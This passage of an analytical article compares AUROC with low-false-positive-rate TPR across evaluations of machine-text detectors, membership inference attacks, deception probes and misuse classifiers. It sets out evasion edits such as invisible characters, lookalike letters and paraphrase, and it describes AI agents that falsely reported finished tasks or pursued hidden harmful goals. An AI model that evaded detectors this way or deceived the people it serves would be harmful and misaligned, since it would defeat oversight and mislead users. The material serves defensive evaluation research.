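| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If an attack halves the gap between the mean human and machine scores from 3 standard deviations to 1.5, the AUROC falls by about an eighth, to a value that still looks respectable. At 1% FPR, however, the detector misses nearly three quarters of the machine text it used to catch. The threshold at that rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean. The average machine text scores 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold before the attack and 0.83 below it afterwards.

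In the last row, the attack has pushed the machine scores below the human ones, and the ROC curve runs below the diagonal. At every threshold, the detector flags a larger share of human texts than of machine texts. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC from 0.14 to 0.86 for machine texts with that edit, but the AUROC for unedited texts would be 0.02.

### Paraphrase in 2023

Krishna and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023). They trained a language model called DIPPER to paraphrase, and its paraphrases cut DetectGPT's TPR at 1% FPR from 70.3% to 4.6%. As a defence, they proposed that companies store their models' output and search it for close matches to a suspicious text.

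The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the same paraphraser has much less effect on some later detectors.

### RAID's eleven edits

Dugan and colleagues tested DIPPER and ten other edits on RAID's machine-generated texts. They assumed an attacker who has one try and knows nothing about the detector, and checked by hand that the edits were inconspicuous. They kept the thresholds that gave a 5% FPR on unedited human texts. The table shows the TPR of five of the twelve detectors.

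| Edit | Binoculars | RADAR | RoBERTa large (trained on GPT-2) | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 66.5% | 85.0% |
| British spelling | 78.2% | 70.8% | 52.4% | 64.9% | 83.6% |
| Missing articles | 74.3% | 67.9% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 71.7% | 73.7% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Changed capitals | 73.8% | 70.4% | 19.3% | 56.5% | 75.8% |
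| Changed digits | 77.1% | 71.0% | 51.7% | 65.8% | 86.0% |
| Misspellings | 78.0% | 69.5% | 39.5% | 65.1% | 78.6% |
| Extra spaces | 70.1% | 66.1% | 40.1% | 66.2% | 84.9% |
| Paraphrase | 80.3% | 67.3% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | 43.5% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
| Lookalike letters | 37.7% | 59.3% | 21.3% | 66.2% | 9.3% |
| Invisible characters | 99.1% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 66.2% | 4.9% |

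The same edit can harm one detector and help another. Swapping in synonyms nearly halves Binoculars' TPR, because it replaces predictable words with less predictable ones, but it raises the TPR of Originality and the RoBERTa classifier. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have improved because the edits made the texts more like its training examples, since the models that chose the synonyms and wrote the paraphrases are about as old as GPT-2 and learned from similar data.

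GPTZero's TPR is exactly 66.2% under four different edits to characters and spacing. It probably cleans up a text before scoring it.

The strangest result is for invisible characters, which have zero width. Dugan and colleagues noticed that detectors tended to flag either nearly all of the texts that contained them or nearly none. Binoculars had a TPR of 99% on these texts, which raises its average over the 12 rows from about 69% to 72%. That TPR isn't necessarily a success, because the table covers only machine texts. A detector that reacted to the invisible characters themselves would get the same TPR, and it would also flag human texts that contained them.

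RAID's table has no AUROCs, but *T-Detect* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures on attacked RAID texts. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.80 and a TPR of 55% at 5% FPR. Its AUROC was lower for recipes than for Reddit posts (0.759 against 0.811), but its TPR at 5% FPR was higher (60% against 48%), so the two ROC curves must cross.

These numbers may be unreliable, since the paper states that an AI system did about 95% of the work and that the results may contain errors. Its main claim also looks wrong. T-Detect divides Fast-DetectGPT's score by √(ν/(ν − 2)), where ν is a fixed number. With ν = 5, this divides every score by about 1.29, which can't change the order of the texts or the AUROC, so something else must explain the reported rise from 0.792 to 0.798.

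### Invisible edits at 0.1% FPR

Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars at a much stricter FPR. They tested about 50 machine texts from RAID for each kind of edit, plus a cleaned copy of each text, in which software had changed lookalike letters back to ordinary ones and deleted invisible characters.

| Machine texts | Mean Binoculars ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.80 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
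| Lookalike letters | 0.93 | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Invisible characters | 0.85 | 2.0% | 62.0% |

A language model reads text as tokens, and a word with a foreign or invisible character inside it no longer matches its usual token and breaks into fragments. The texts with invisible characters averaged 506 tokens before cleaning and 279 afterwards. The model's probabilities then apply to these fragments and no longer measure how predictable the wording was.

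Binoculars caught 99.1% of texts with invisible characters in RAID's test but only 2.0% in Cui and colleagues' test. Different thresholds could explain the gap. Binoculars flags a text when its ratio falls below the threshold. Cui and colleagues' threshold for 0.1% FPR was near 0.80, so most texts with a ratio around 0.85 passed as human. RAID's thresholds for 5% FPR appear, from their size, to be on the scale 1 − B. If so, they correspond to ratios between about 0.90 and 0.92, and a text with a ratio of 0.85 would be flagged. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether Binoculars catches nearly all machine texts with this edit or almost none.

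Cleaning did not fully restore the TPR to 75.5%, but the three rows contain different texts, with only about 50 in each, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference. Cleaning caused no extra false positives among 7,521 human texts. Paraphrasing and synonym swaps leave nothing to clean, so Binoculars still caught only 45.9% of paraphrased texts and 14.5% of texts with synonyms swapped in.

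Cui and colleagues then applied each of the eleven edits separately to the same 1,000 human texts. NormDetect, which cleans every text first, flagged one text with extra paragraph breaks and none under nine other edits. Binoculars without cleaning did not meet the study's 1% false-positive limit on texts with invisible characters. No detector in that comparison met the limit on paraphrased texts.

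### Human passages in machine text

An edit can also mix human and machine writing. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* replaced between 5% and 50% of each machine text with passages from a human continuation of the same opening. The next table shows the results when the human passages were placed at random, averaged over six replacement rates and nine combinations of dataset and generator. It gives partial AUROC as an average TPR.

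| Detector | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, mixed | Average TPR at 0–5% FPR, unedited | Average TPR at 0–5% FPR, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.976 | 0.788 | 90.2% | 39.9% |
| Entropy gap | 0.974 | 0.710 | 89.6% | 41.8% |
| LRR | 0.952 | 0.599 | 67.4% | 18.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.871 | 0.427 | 53.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank | 0.949 | 0.068 | 67.7% | 0.5% |

Under attack, Binoculars loses about a fifth of its AUROC but more than half of its average TPR at low FPRs. On mixed texts, it has a clearly higher AUROC than the entropy gap, which compares how surprising the words are with the level of surprise expected from the model's predictions. At low FPRs, however, the entropy gap has a slightly higher TPR.

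The rank detector falls far below the diagonal. Its average TPR in this range was 0.5%, compared with the 2.5% expected from random flagging. The detector averages the position of each token in the model's list of predictions, so a few unusual words can dominate the score. In a text of 200 tokens, one word that the model ranked 20,000th raises the average rank by 100. Mixed texts therefore scored as more human than the purely human ones.

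Log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the tokens, has an AUROC below 0.5 but an average TPR four times that of random flagging. A single ROC curve could have both properties if it started above the diagonal and later dipped below it. Here, the cause may be averaging over different kinds of text, because log-likelihood works almost perfectly on unedited stories and hardly at all on encyclopaedia passages.

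The study's remedy is to clip the scores, which limits how much any single token can count against machine authorship. On mixed texts, this raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.788 to 0.951 and its average TPR at low FPRs from 39.9% to 67.5%. On unedited texts, clipping lowered the average TPR by 2.9 percentage points but the AUROC by only 0.001, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would miss the drop in detection.

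No remedy works if the edits are heavy enough. The study proves this for a simplified model of text, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Let D be the logarithm of the largest factor by which the language model's probability for any token exceeds that of the human source closest to it. Detection becomes impossible once the share of replaced tokens, ε, is large enough:

ε ≥ 1 − exp(−D)

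If the model is never more than twice as likely as some human writer to choose a given token, D is log 2, and replacing half the tokens can give the edited text the same distribution as that writer's text. Half the model's probability for any token is at most the writer's probability, so well-chosen replacements can make up the difference exactly. The ROC curve for telling the two kinds of text apart is then the diagonal.

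### Nine detectors under paraphrase

All these tests changed only the machine texts, except for Cui and colleagues' check on human texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, made the same edits to both kinds of text. They sampled 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from RAID, which has eleven edits, and the same numbers from another benchmark, DetectRL, which has seven. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the unedited human texts. On the other half, the nine detectors flagged 1.1% of texts on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL, close to the intended 1%.

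They took DetectRL's texts from its source files because, in two of its prepared datasets, about a third of the records labelled human contain machine text. Such errors distort results most at a low FPR. In the normal model with a gap of 3, they would lower the AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.82, but the TPR at 1% FPR from 75% to about 3%, because mislabelled machine texts would fill the top 1% of the scores labelled human.

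Shill and Nandi calculate AUROC in two ways. The one-sided AUROC compares edited machine texts with unedited human texts, as most earlier tests do. The two-sided AUROC compares edited machine texts with edited human texts. The table gives their results for DIPPER's paraphrases on RAID. The last column is the share of paraphrased human texts that each detector flags at its original threshold.

| Detector | AUROC, unedited | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR, unedited | TPR, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
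|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
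| LogRank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

Paraphrasing raises the one-sided AUROC of five of the nine detectors but lowers the true-positive rate (TPR) of all nine at a 1% false-positive rate. The changes in both metrics are statistically significant for Binoculars, though the 95% interval for its drop in TPR is wide, from 0.8 to 12.9 percentage points.

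The drop in TPR did not recur on DetectRL, where paraphrase raised the TPR of five detectors, including Binoculars, from 73% to 78%. Paraphrase can therefore make the two measures conflict, but it doesn't always do so.

Shill and Nandi conclude that running a text once through the paraphraser DIPPER no longer hides it from most detectors. They don't extend this conclusion to paraphrasers built for evasion, and they cite one, trained against detectors, that reduced average TPR to 0.1% at 1% FPR.

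### How AUROC can rise while the TPR falls

An attack can shift machine scores up or down and can also bring them closer together. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made machine scores more uniform. In an invented example, human scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Machine scores have mean 1.8 and standard deviation 2 before an attack, and mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.7 after it.

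| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 26% | 2% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 40% | 15% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 53% | 47% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 60% | 68% |
| TPR at 50% FPR | 82% | 99% |

Before the attack, 18% of machine texts score below the average human text, and these appear in many of the pairs where the human text scores higher than the machine text. The attack leaves only 1% of machine texts below that average, so the AUROC rises. It also lowers the scores of the highest-scoring machine texts. The share of machine texts above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% FPR, falls from 40% to 15%.

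The two curves cross at an FPR of about 7%. The attack lowers the detector's true-positive rate at FPRs below that point and raises it at FPRs above it. AUROC mostly reflects the much wider range above 7%.

This problem was more extreme for RADAR. Adding invisible characters to the machine texts raised its one-sided AUROC from 0.87 to 0.96 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 24% to 0%. Almost all the edited machine texts scored above most human texts but below the few highest-scoring human texts, which set the threshold.

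### When both kinds of text carry the edit

The results for invisible characters change completely once human texts contain them too. These are the figures for six of the detectors on RAID:

| Detector | AUROC, unedited | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Edited machine texts flagged | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| LogRank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
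| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

Log-likelihood appears to become a nearly perfect detector because it separates edited texts from unedited ones. It flags 98% of human texts with the edit, slightly more than the share of machine texts it flags, so a flag is not evidence that a language model wrote the text. The RoBERTa classifier fails in the opposite direction. Reversing its score would also detect only the edit, even though the AUROC would apparently be 0.98.

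Shill and Nandi measure each shift in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. In their example, invisible characters raise the average human score by 2.3 units and the average machine score by 1.4. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

In one test, a better scoring model made Fast-DetectGPT falsely flag more human texts containing invisible characters. With GPT-Neo, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on unedited RAID texts and flagged 2% of the human texts with invisible characters. With the Falcon-7B pair, its AUROC rose to 0.85, but it flagged 99.9% of those human texts.

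The two benchmarks include 162 combinations of detector and edit. The one-sided AUROC was higher than the original in 39 of them, significantly so in 31. The two-sided AUROC rose slightly in a few combinations, but never significantly, and it was significantly lower in 93.

The 98% figure probably exaggerates the danger to honest writers. The edit puts invisible characters throughout the text, whereas someone who copies a paragraph from a web page might pick up one or two. If only people with something to hide used the edit, the one-sided comparison would be right, but then searching for the invisible characters would be enough, without a detector.

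Paraphrase and translation are more realistic, since honest writers use such tools. On DetectRL, translating texts into another language and back raised RADAR's one-sided AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.55, and it flagged 37% of the translated human texts. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the rules. Flagging a student who was allowed to use translation software is a false accusation, but some schools would want to know if a student had used a language model to reword their own essay.

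Even shortening a text can have this effect. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74% at the same threshold, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length. Fast-DetectGPT's TPR dropped from 72% to 32%, and it still flagged only 1% of the short human texts.

### Why refitting the threshold hides the harm

Many evaluations choose a new threshold for every attack. DetectRL's evaluation included edited human texts, but it compared them with unedited machine texts and chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J each time. Shill and Nandi point out that such a test can't show how many more people a detector would wrongly flag, because the threshold changes whenever the human scores change.

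In the normal model, a ROC curve can completely hide the effect of an attack. Suppose human scores average 0, machine scores average 3, and an edit raises every score by 2. The original threshold for 1% FPR is 2.33.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided AUROC | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two-sided AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, threshold refitted on edited human texts | 75% | 75% |
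| Machine texts flagged at the original threshold | 75% | 99.6% |
| Human texts flagged at the original threshold | 1% | 37% |

Only the last row shows the harm. The two-sided AUROC doesn't change, because both groups have moved by the same amount. The TPR at a refitted 1% FPR doesn't change either. Like any other refitted measure, it misses the harm because the new threshold is chosen to return the FPR to 1%.

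A user can't refit the threshold in this way without knowing which texts have been edited. In practice, they have to use one threshold for both edited and unedited texts. If one honest writer in ten paraphrased their work with DIPPER, Binoculars' overall FPR at Shill and Nandi's threshold would be about 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14% = 2.3%, more than twice the intended rate. Most of the texts falsely flagged would be from the writers who used DIPPER.

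To evaluate an attack, researchers need to set the detector's threshold once, on unedited human texts, and then measure the true-positive and false-positive rates at that threshold on edited texts. Shill and Nandi recommend reporting both the share of edited human texts and the share of edited machine texts that the detector flags.

### Which edits can a detector undo?

Edits that only change characters are reversible. Shill and Nandi cleaned the edited texts and scored them again without changing the thresholds. For texts with invisible characters, every detector returned to its original performance, and log-likelihood's FPR fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. After the lookalike letters in RAID's texts were repaired, the detectors caught 86% to 104% as many texts as they had caught before the edits. This supports the view that cleaning works better than Cui and colleagues' small samples suggest.

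Cleaning can itself cause false positives. When it used Unicode's full list of 1,861 lookalike characters instead of a table of 47, the FPR on unedited human texts rose for four of the nine detectors. The full list altered 15% of the unedited RAID texts, compared with 3% for the short table.

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence, scoring five paraphrases of a text instead of the text itself. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unedited texts from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser's style had replaced much of the evidence about who wrote the original.

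Software can't undo synonym swaps. They changed about a fifth of the words in a typical text and cut Binoculars' TPR at 1% FPR from 74% to 30%. For this attack, the two-sided AUROC (0.80) is higher than the one-sided AUROC (0.67) because synonyms also make human texts look less like machine text. But honest writers have little reason to swap a fifth of their words, so the one-sided figure is closer to what a user would face. None of the zero-shot detectors flagged more than 0.3% of human texts with synonyms. The edit therefore harms detection only by letting machine text through, which the TPR at the original threshold measures directly.

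## Does the same gap appear in detectors of deception, misuse and training data?

Any detector that compares a score with a threshold can have a high AUROC and still catch few of its targets at a low FPR. Besides machine-generated text, researchers use such detectors to find records that a model was trained on, deceptive statements by a model, and harmful requests sent to a model. In each case, the FPR is the share of non-target items that the detector flags.

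### Was this record used to train the model?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, correctly identifying someone's file as training data reveals that they were a patient there. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to measure how much the models reveal about their training data.

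*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from that sample or a new one. The attacker can query the model and has to guess whether the record came from the sample.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which measures how far its prediction was from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss were used in training. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with another 25,000 pictures left out of training for comparison. The attack's balanced accuracy was about 60%, but at 0.1% FPR it identified none of the training pictures.

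The attack did worse than random on the pictures it rated most likely to be in the training set. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. An easy picture has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. A high loss is much better evidence of non-membership, and the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. An attacker could therefore use this method to rule people out of the hospital's files, but not to confirm that someone was in them.

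For this reason, Carlini and colleagues rejected balanced accuracy and AUROC as measures of such attacks. Balanced accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, and AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs, including those no attacker would accept. They asked researchers to report the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the ROC curve on logarithmic axes.

Like Tang and colleagues, they imagined two attacks that are equally good on average, one of which gives certain results for 0.1% of people. The example is more convincing here than for text detection, because exposing one patient in a thousand is a breach of privacy even if the attacker learns nothing about the other 999.

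### Which attacks changed places?

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), corrects for easy and difficult pictures, much as Binoculars corrects for strange subjects. The attacker trains 256 models of the same type on random halves of the data, so that half of them have seen a given picture and half haven't. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the picture's correct label and converts it to

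φ = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

This makes the values roughly normal. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained on the picture and another to the values from models that weren't. The score is the density of the target model's φ under the first distribution divided by its density under the second.

The next table compares LiRA with five earlier attacks, each named after the researchers who proposed it. CIFAR-100 is a harder image dataset with more categories.

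| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom (loss alone) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

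Ranking the five earlier attacks by TPR instead of accuracy nearly reverses their order. On CIFAR-100, the loss attack has the highest accuracy of the five and the lowest TPR. Long's attack has the lowest accuracy on both datasets but the highest TPR of the five on CIFAR-10, because it gives confident predictions only for the most unusual images. LiRA ranks first on every measure in the table, so accuracy would have identified the best attack but not the second best.

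The ranking of the models under attack also changed with the metric. By AUROC, models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy were easier to attack. At low FPRs, however, the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack than an ImageNet model with a larger gap, so a developer who judged privacy by AUROC would have misjudged which of the two was more vulnerable.

LiRA's TPR of 2.2% at 0.001% FPR on CIFAR-10 is less certain. With 25,000 non-members, a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack ten times, but even then the threshold depends on two or three false positives.

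### Membership inference on language models

By 2025, TPR at a low FPR had become the usual measure of these attacks, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). The paper adds that estimating it by the standard game is often impractical because it requires training too many models. One of Carlini and colleagues' small image classifiers took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them was practical, but nobody can train a large language model hundreds of times for an attack.

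Attacks that avoid this cost have had little success. *EL-MIA* (2025) tests whether an attacker can tell which sensitive details a language model was trained on. It compares seven methods on models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. On mixed data, the best method had an AUROC of 0.62 on the largest model and a TPR of 10.0% at 5% FPR. The weakest had an AUROC of 0.51 on the smallest model and a TPR of 5.4%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

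The attacks are weak by both measures, so AUROC is not misleading here. In the normal model with equal spreads, AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.51 correspond to TPRs of about 11% and 5% at 5% FPR, almost exactly the rates *EL-MIA* reports.

The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) covers 18 methods and every stage of a language model's training. It matches members and non-members on three characteristics, so an attack can't succeed merely by recognising a difference between the two collections. The best attack had an AUROC of 0.68.

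That figure shows that current attacks are poor on average, but not that the training data is safe. An attack that recognised 36% of the training records with certainty and guessed about the rest would also have an AUROC of 0.68. An attack with the same AUROC but normally distributed scores with equal spreads would have a TPR of only about 5% at 1% FPR, and would be a much smaller threat to privacy.

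### From privacy to alignment

The forum post *PSA*, by someone who works on differential privacy (a mathematical method for protecting personal data), asks AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, to adopt the standard that Carlini and colleagues set for privacy. It recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and plotting the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic.

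The post responds to an Anthropic blog post about detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's classifiers had AUROCs of 97% to 99%, which left little room to show that a new one was better. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the plots below 5% FPR, so readers could estimate the TPR at 1% FPR but not at 0.1%. The author argues that if researchers agreed on which FPRs to use, someone could show that a new classifier raised the best TPR from 80% to 99%. A respondent welcomed the suggestion and supplied a logarithmic version of Anthropic's main plot and a table of TPRs.

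The argument for comparing classifiers this way is sound, but the analogy with privacy is weaker. The post draws it because rare events matter in both fields. A privacy attacker can act on just a few certain guesses, but a monitor that identified only one of every thousand deceptive replies with certainty would let the other 999 through. A monitor needs a low FPR mainly because honest replies vastly outnumber deceptive ones, and it also needs a high TPR.

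### Reading deception from a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one to detect deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training data pairs each factual statement with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

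The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. Its reported TPR at 1% FPR was also at least 96%, so at first there seemed to be no gap.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, but the code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the calibration replies. Setting the threshold on whole replies lowered the TPR on one role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, with an FPR above 1%. The mistake could not have affected the probe's AUROC.

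Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and two other detectors on models prompted to lie and on models they had trained to hide something. One of the trained models treated the user as a woman, choosing French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives median results.

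| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations while the model answers that question. The last detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes or no when answering 50 unrelated questions.

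On trained lies, the two probes have the same AUROC but very different balanced accuracies. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means it flagged lies only four percentage points more often than honest replies. For the other probe, the difference was 30 points. Any detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has some threshold at which the difference is at least 29 points, so the Alpaca threshold was badly placed for Goldowsky-Dill's probe. Someone auditing a new model would have no labelled lies to help them find a better threshold.

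Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe with the original instructions on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The mean AUROC was 0.689, but scores for individual datasets ranged from 0.984, for lies in a game of persuasion, to 0.374, for lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew. On the pressure dataset, honest replies tended to score higher than lies. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. AUROC shows these failures if researchers report it for each dataset.

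### Deceptive agents

The clearest gap between AUROC and TPR at a low false-positive rate comes from agents, models that carry out tasks using software. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as a broken file or a conflicting order. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label, so it wrote a text file, attached it under the original name and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

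The researchers replayed agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The results below are for transcripts from Gemini models. Falsification means making an explicit false claim. The combined detector also covers concealment and evasive wording.

| Target | Deceptive runs | Honest runs | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 2% FPR | at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
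| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

For an AUROC of 0.979, the equal-spread normal model predicts a TPR of about 71% at 1% FPR. The probe caught seven of 37 deceptive runs, or 19%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the TPR runs from about 8% to 35%, but even the upper end is about half the predicted value.

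Zhang and colleagues also measured the TPR per run but set the FPR per turn, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. But if the AUROC compares whole runs, the guarantee f × (1 − T) ≤ 1 − AUROC means that a detector with a TPR of 18.9% can have flagged at most 2.6% of honest runs. The false alarms would then have to cluster in a few runs, and the mismatch would not explain the low TPR. The guarantee sets no such limit where the TPR is 100%, so the last column may overstate performance.

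A set of 295 honest runs is too small to measure the TPR at the 0.1% FPR that the forum post recommends, because a single false alarm would already be 0.3% of those runs.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model should have known was false. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. In one set of scenarios, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

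A difference of one percentage point in AUROC could matter at a low FPR. In the equal-spread normal model, these AUROCs correspond to TPRs of 79% and 69% at 1% FPR. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that real curves can be far from the model, so this conversion may be unreliable.

High AUROC and high TPR can also occur together. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which actually had it. The probe separated the lies from the truthful denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set beforehand on data similar to the probe's training data, it caught 94% of the lies with an FPR of 3%.

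Even a low TPR can be useful if a model deceives repeatedly. A probe that catches 19% of deceptive runs has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 15 if its misses are independent, but they may not be. If a model tells a kind of lie that the probe gives low scores, as in Natarajan and colleagues' worst dataset, more runs won't help much.

### False alarms on real traffic

Developers of misuse classifiers can measure false alarms more directly by running a classifier on their customers' requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most test thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged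 0.05% of production traffic.

This flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms. As long as the system flags harmful requests more often than harmless ones, its FPR can't be higher than 0.05%. The flag rate can't show how many flags were correct. For example, if one in 10,000 requests was harmful and the system caught every harmful request, a fifth of its flags would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original version of the system, but their comparison of systems gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% to 0.038% for two intermediate designs. By those figures, the final system's main advantages are its resistance to attack and its cost, which is 3.5% of the previous generation's. Human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation.

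These results are at fixed thresholds, so they can't be converted into an AUROC. The normal model with equal spreads gives some idea of how much an AUROC from a balanced test set would leave undetermined. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.05% and at 5.5%, a rate that matters for the system's design.

| AUROC | TPR at 0.05% FPR | TPR at 5.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 77% |
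| 0.99 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 86% | 99.7% |

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 would therefore miss half of the harmful requests if it had to decide alone at 0.05% FPR.

A low flag rate on all traffic can also hide a high FPR for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, but 26.05% on the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Such questions are rare in ordinary traffic, so they hardly affect the overall rate, but a chemist might ask them every day. Larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on these questions at the same level of protection.

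### When a false alarm costs only a second check

Cunningham and colleagues' system does not let one classifier decide alone. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

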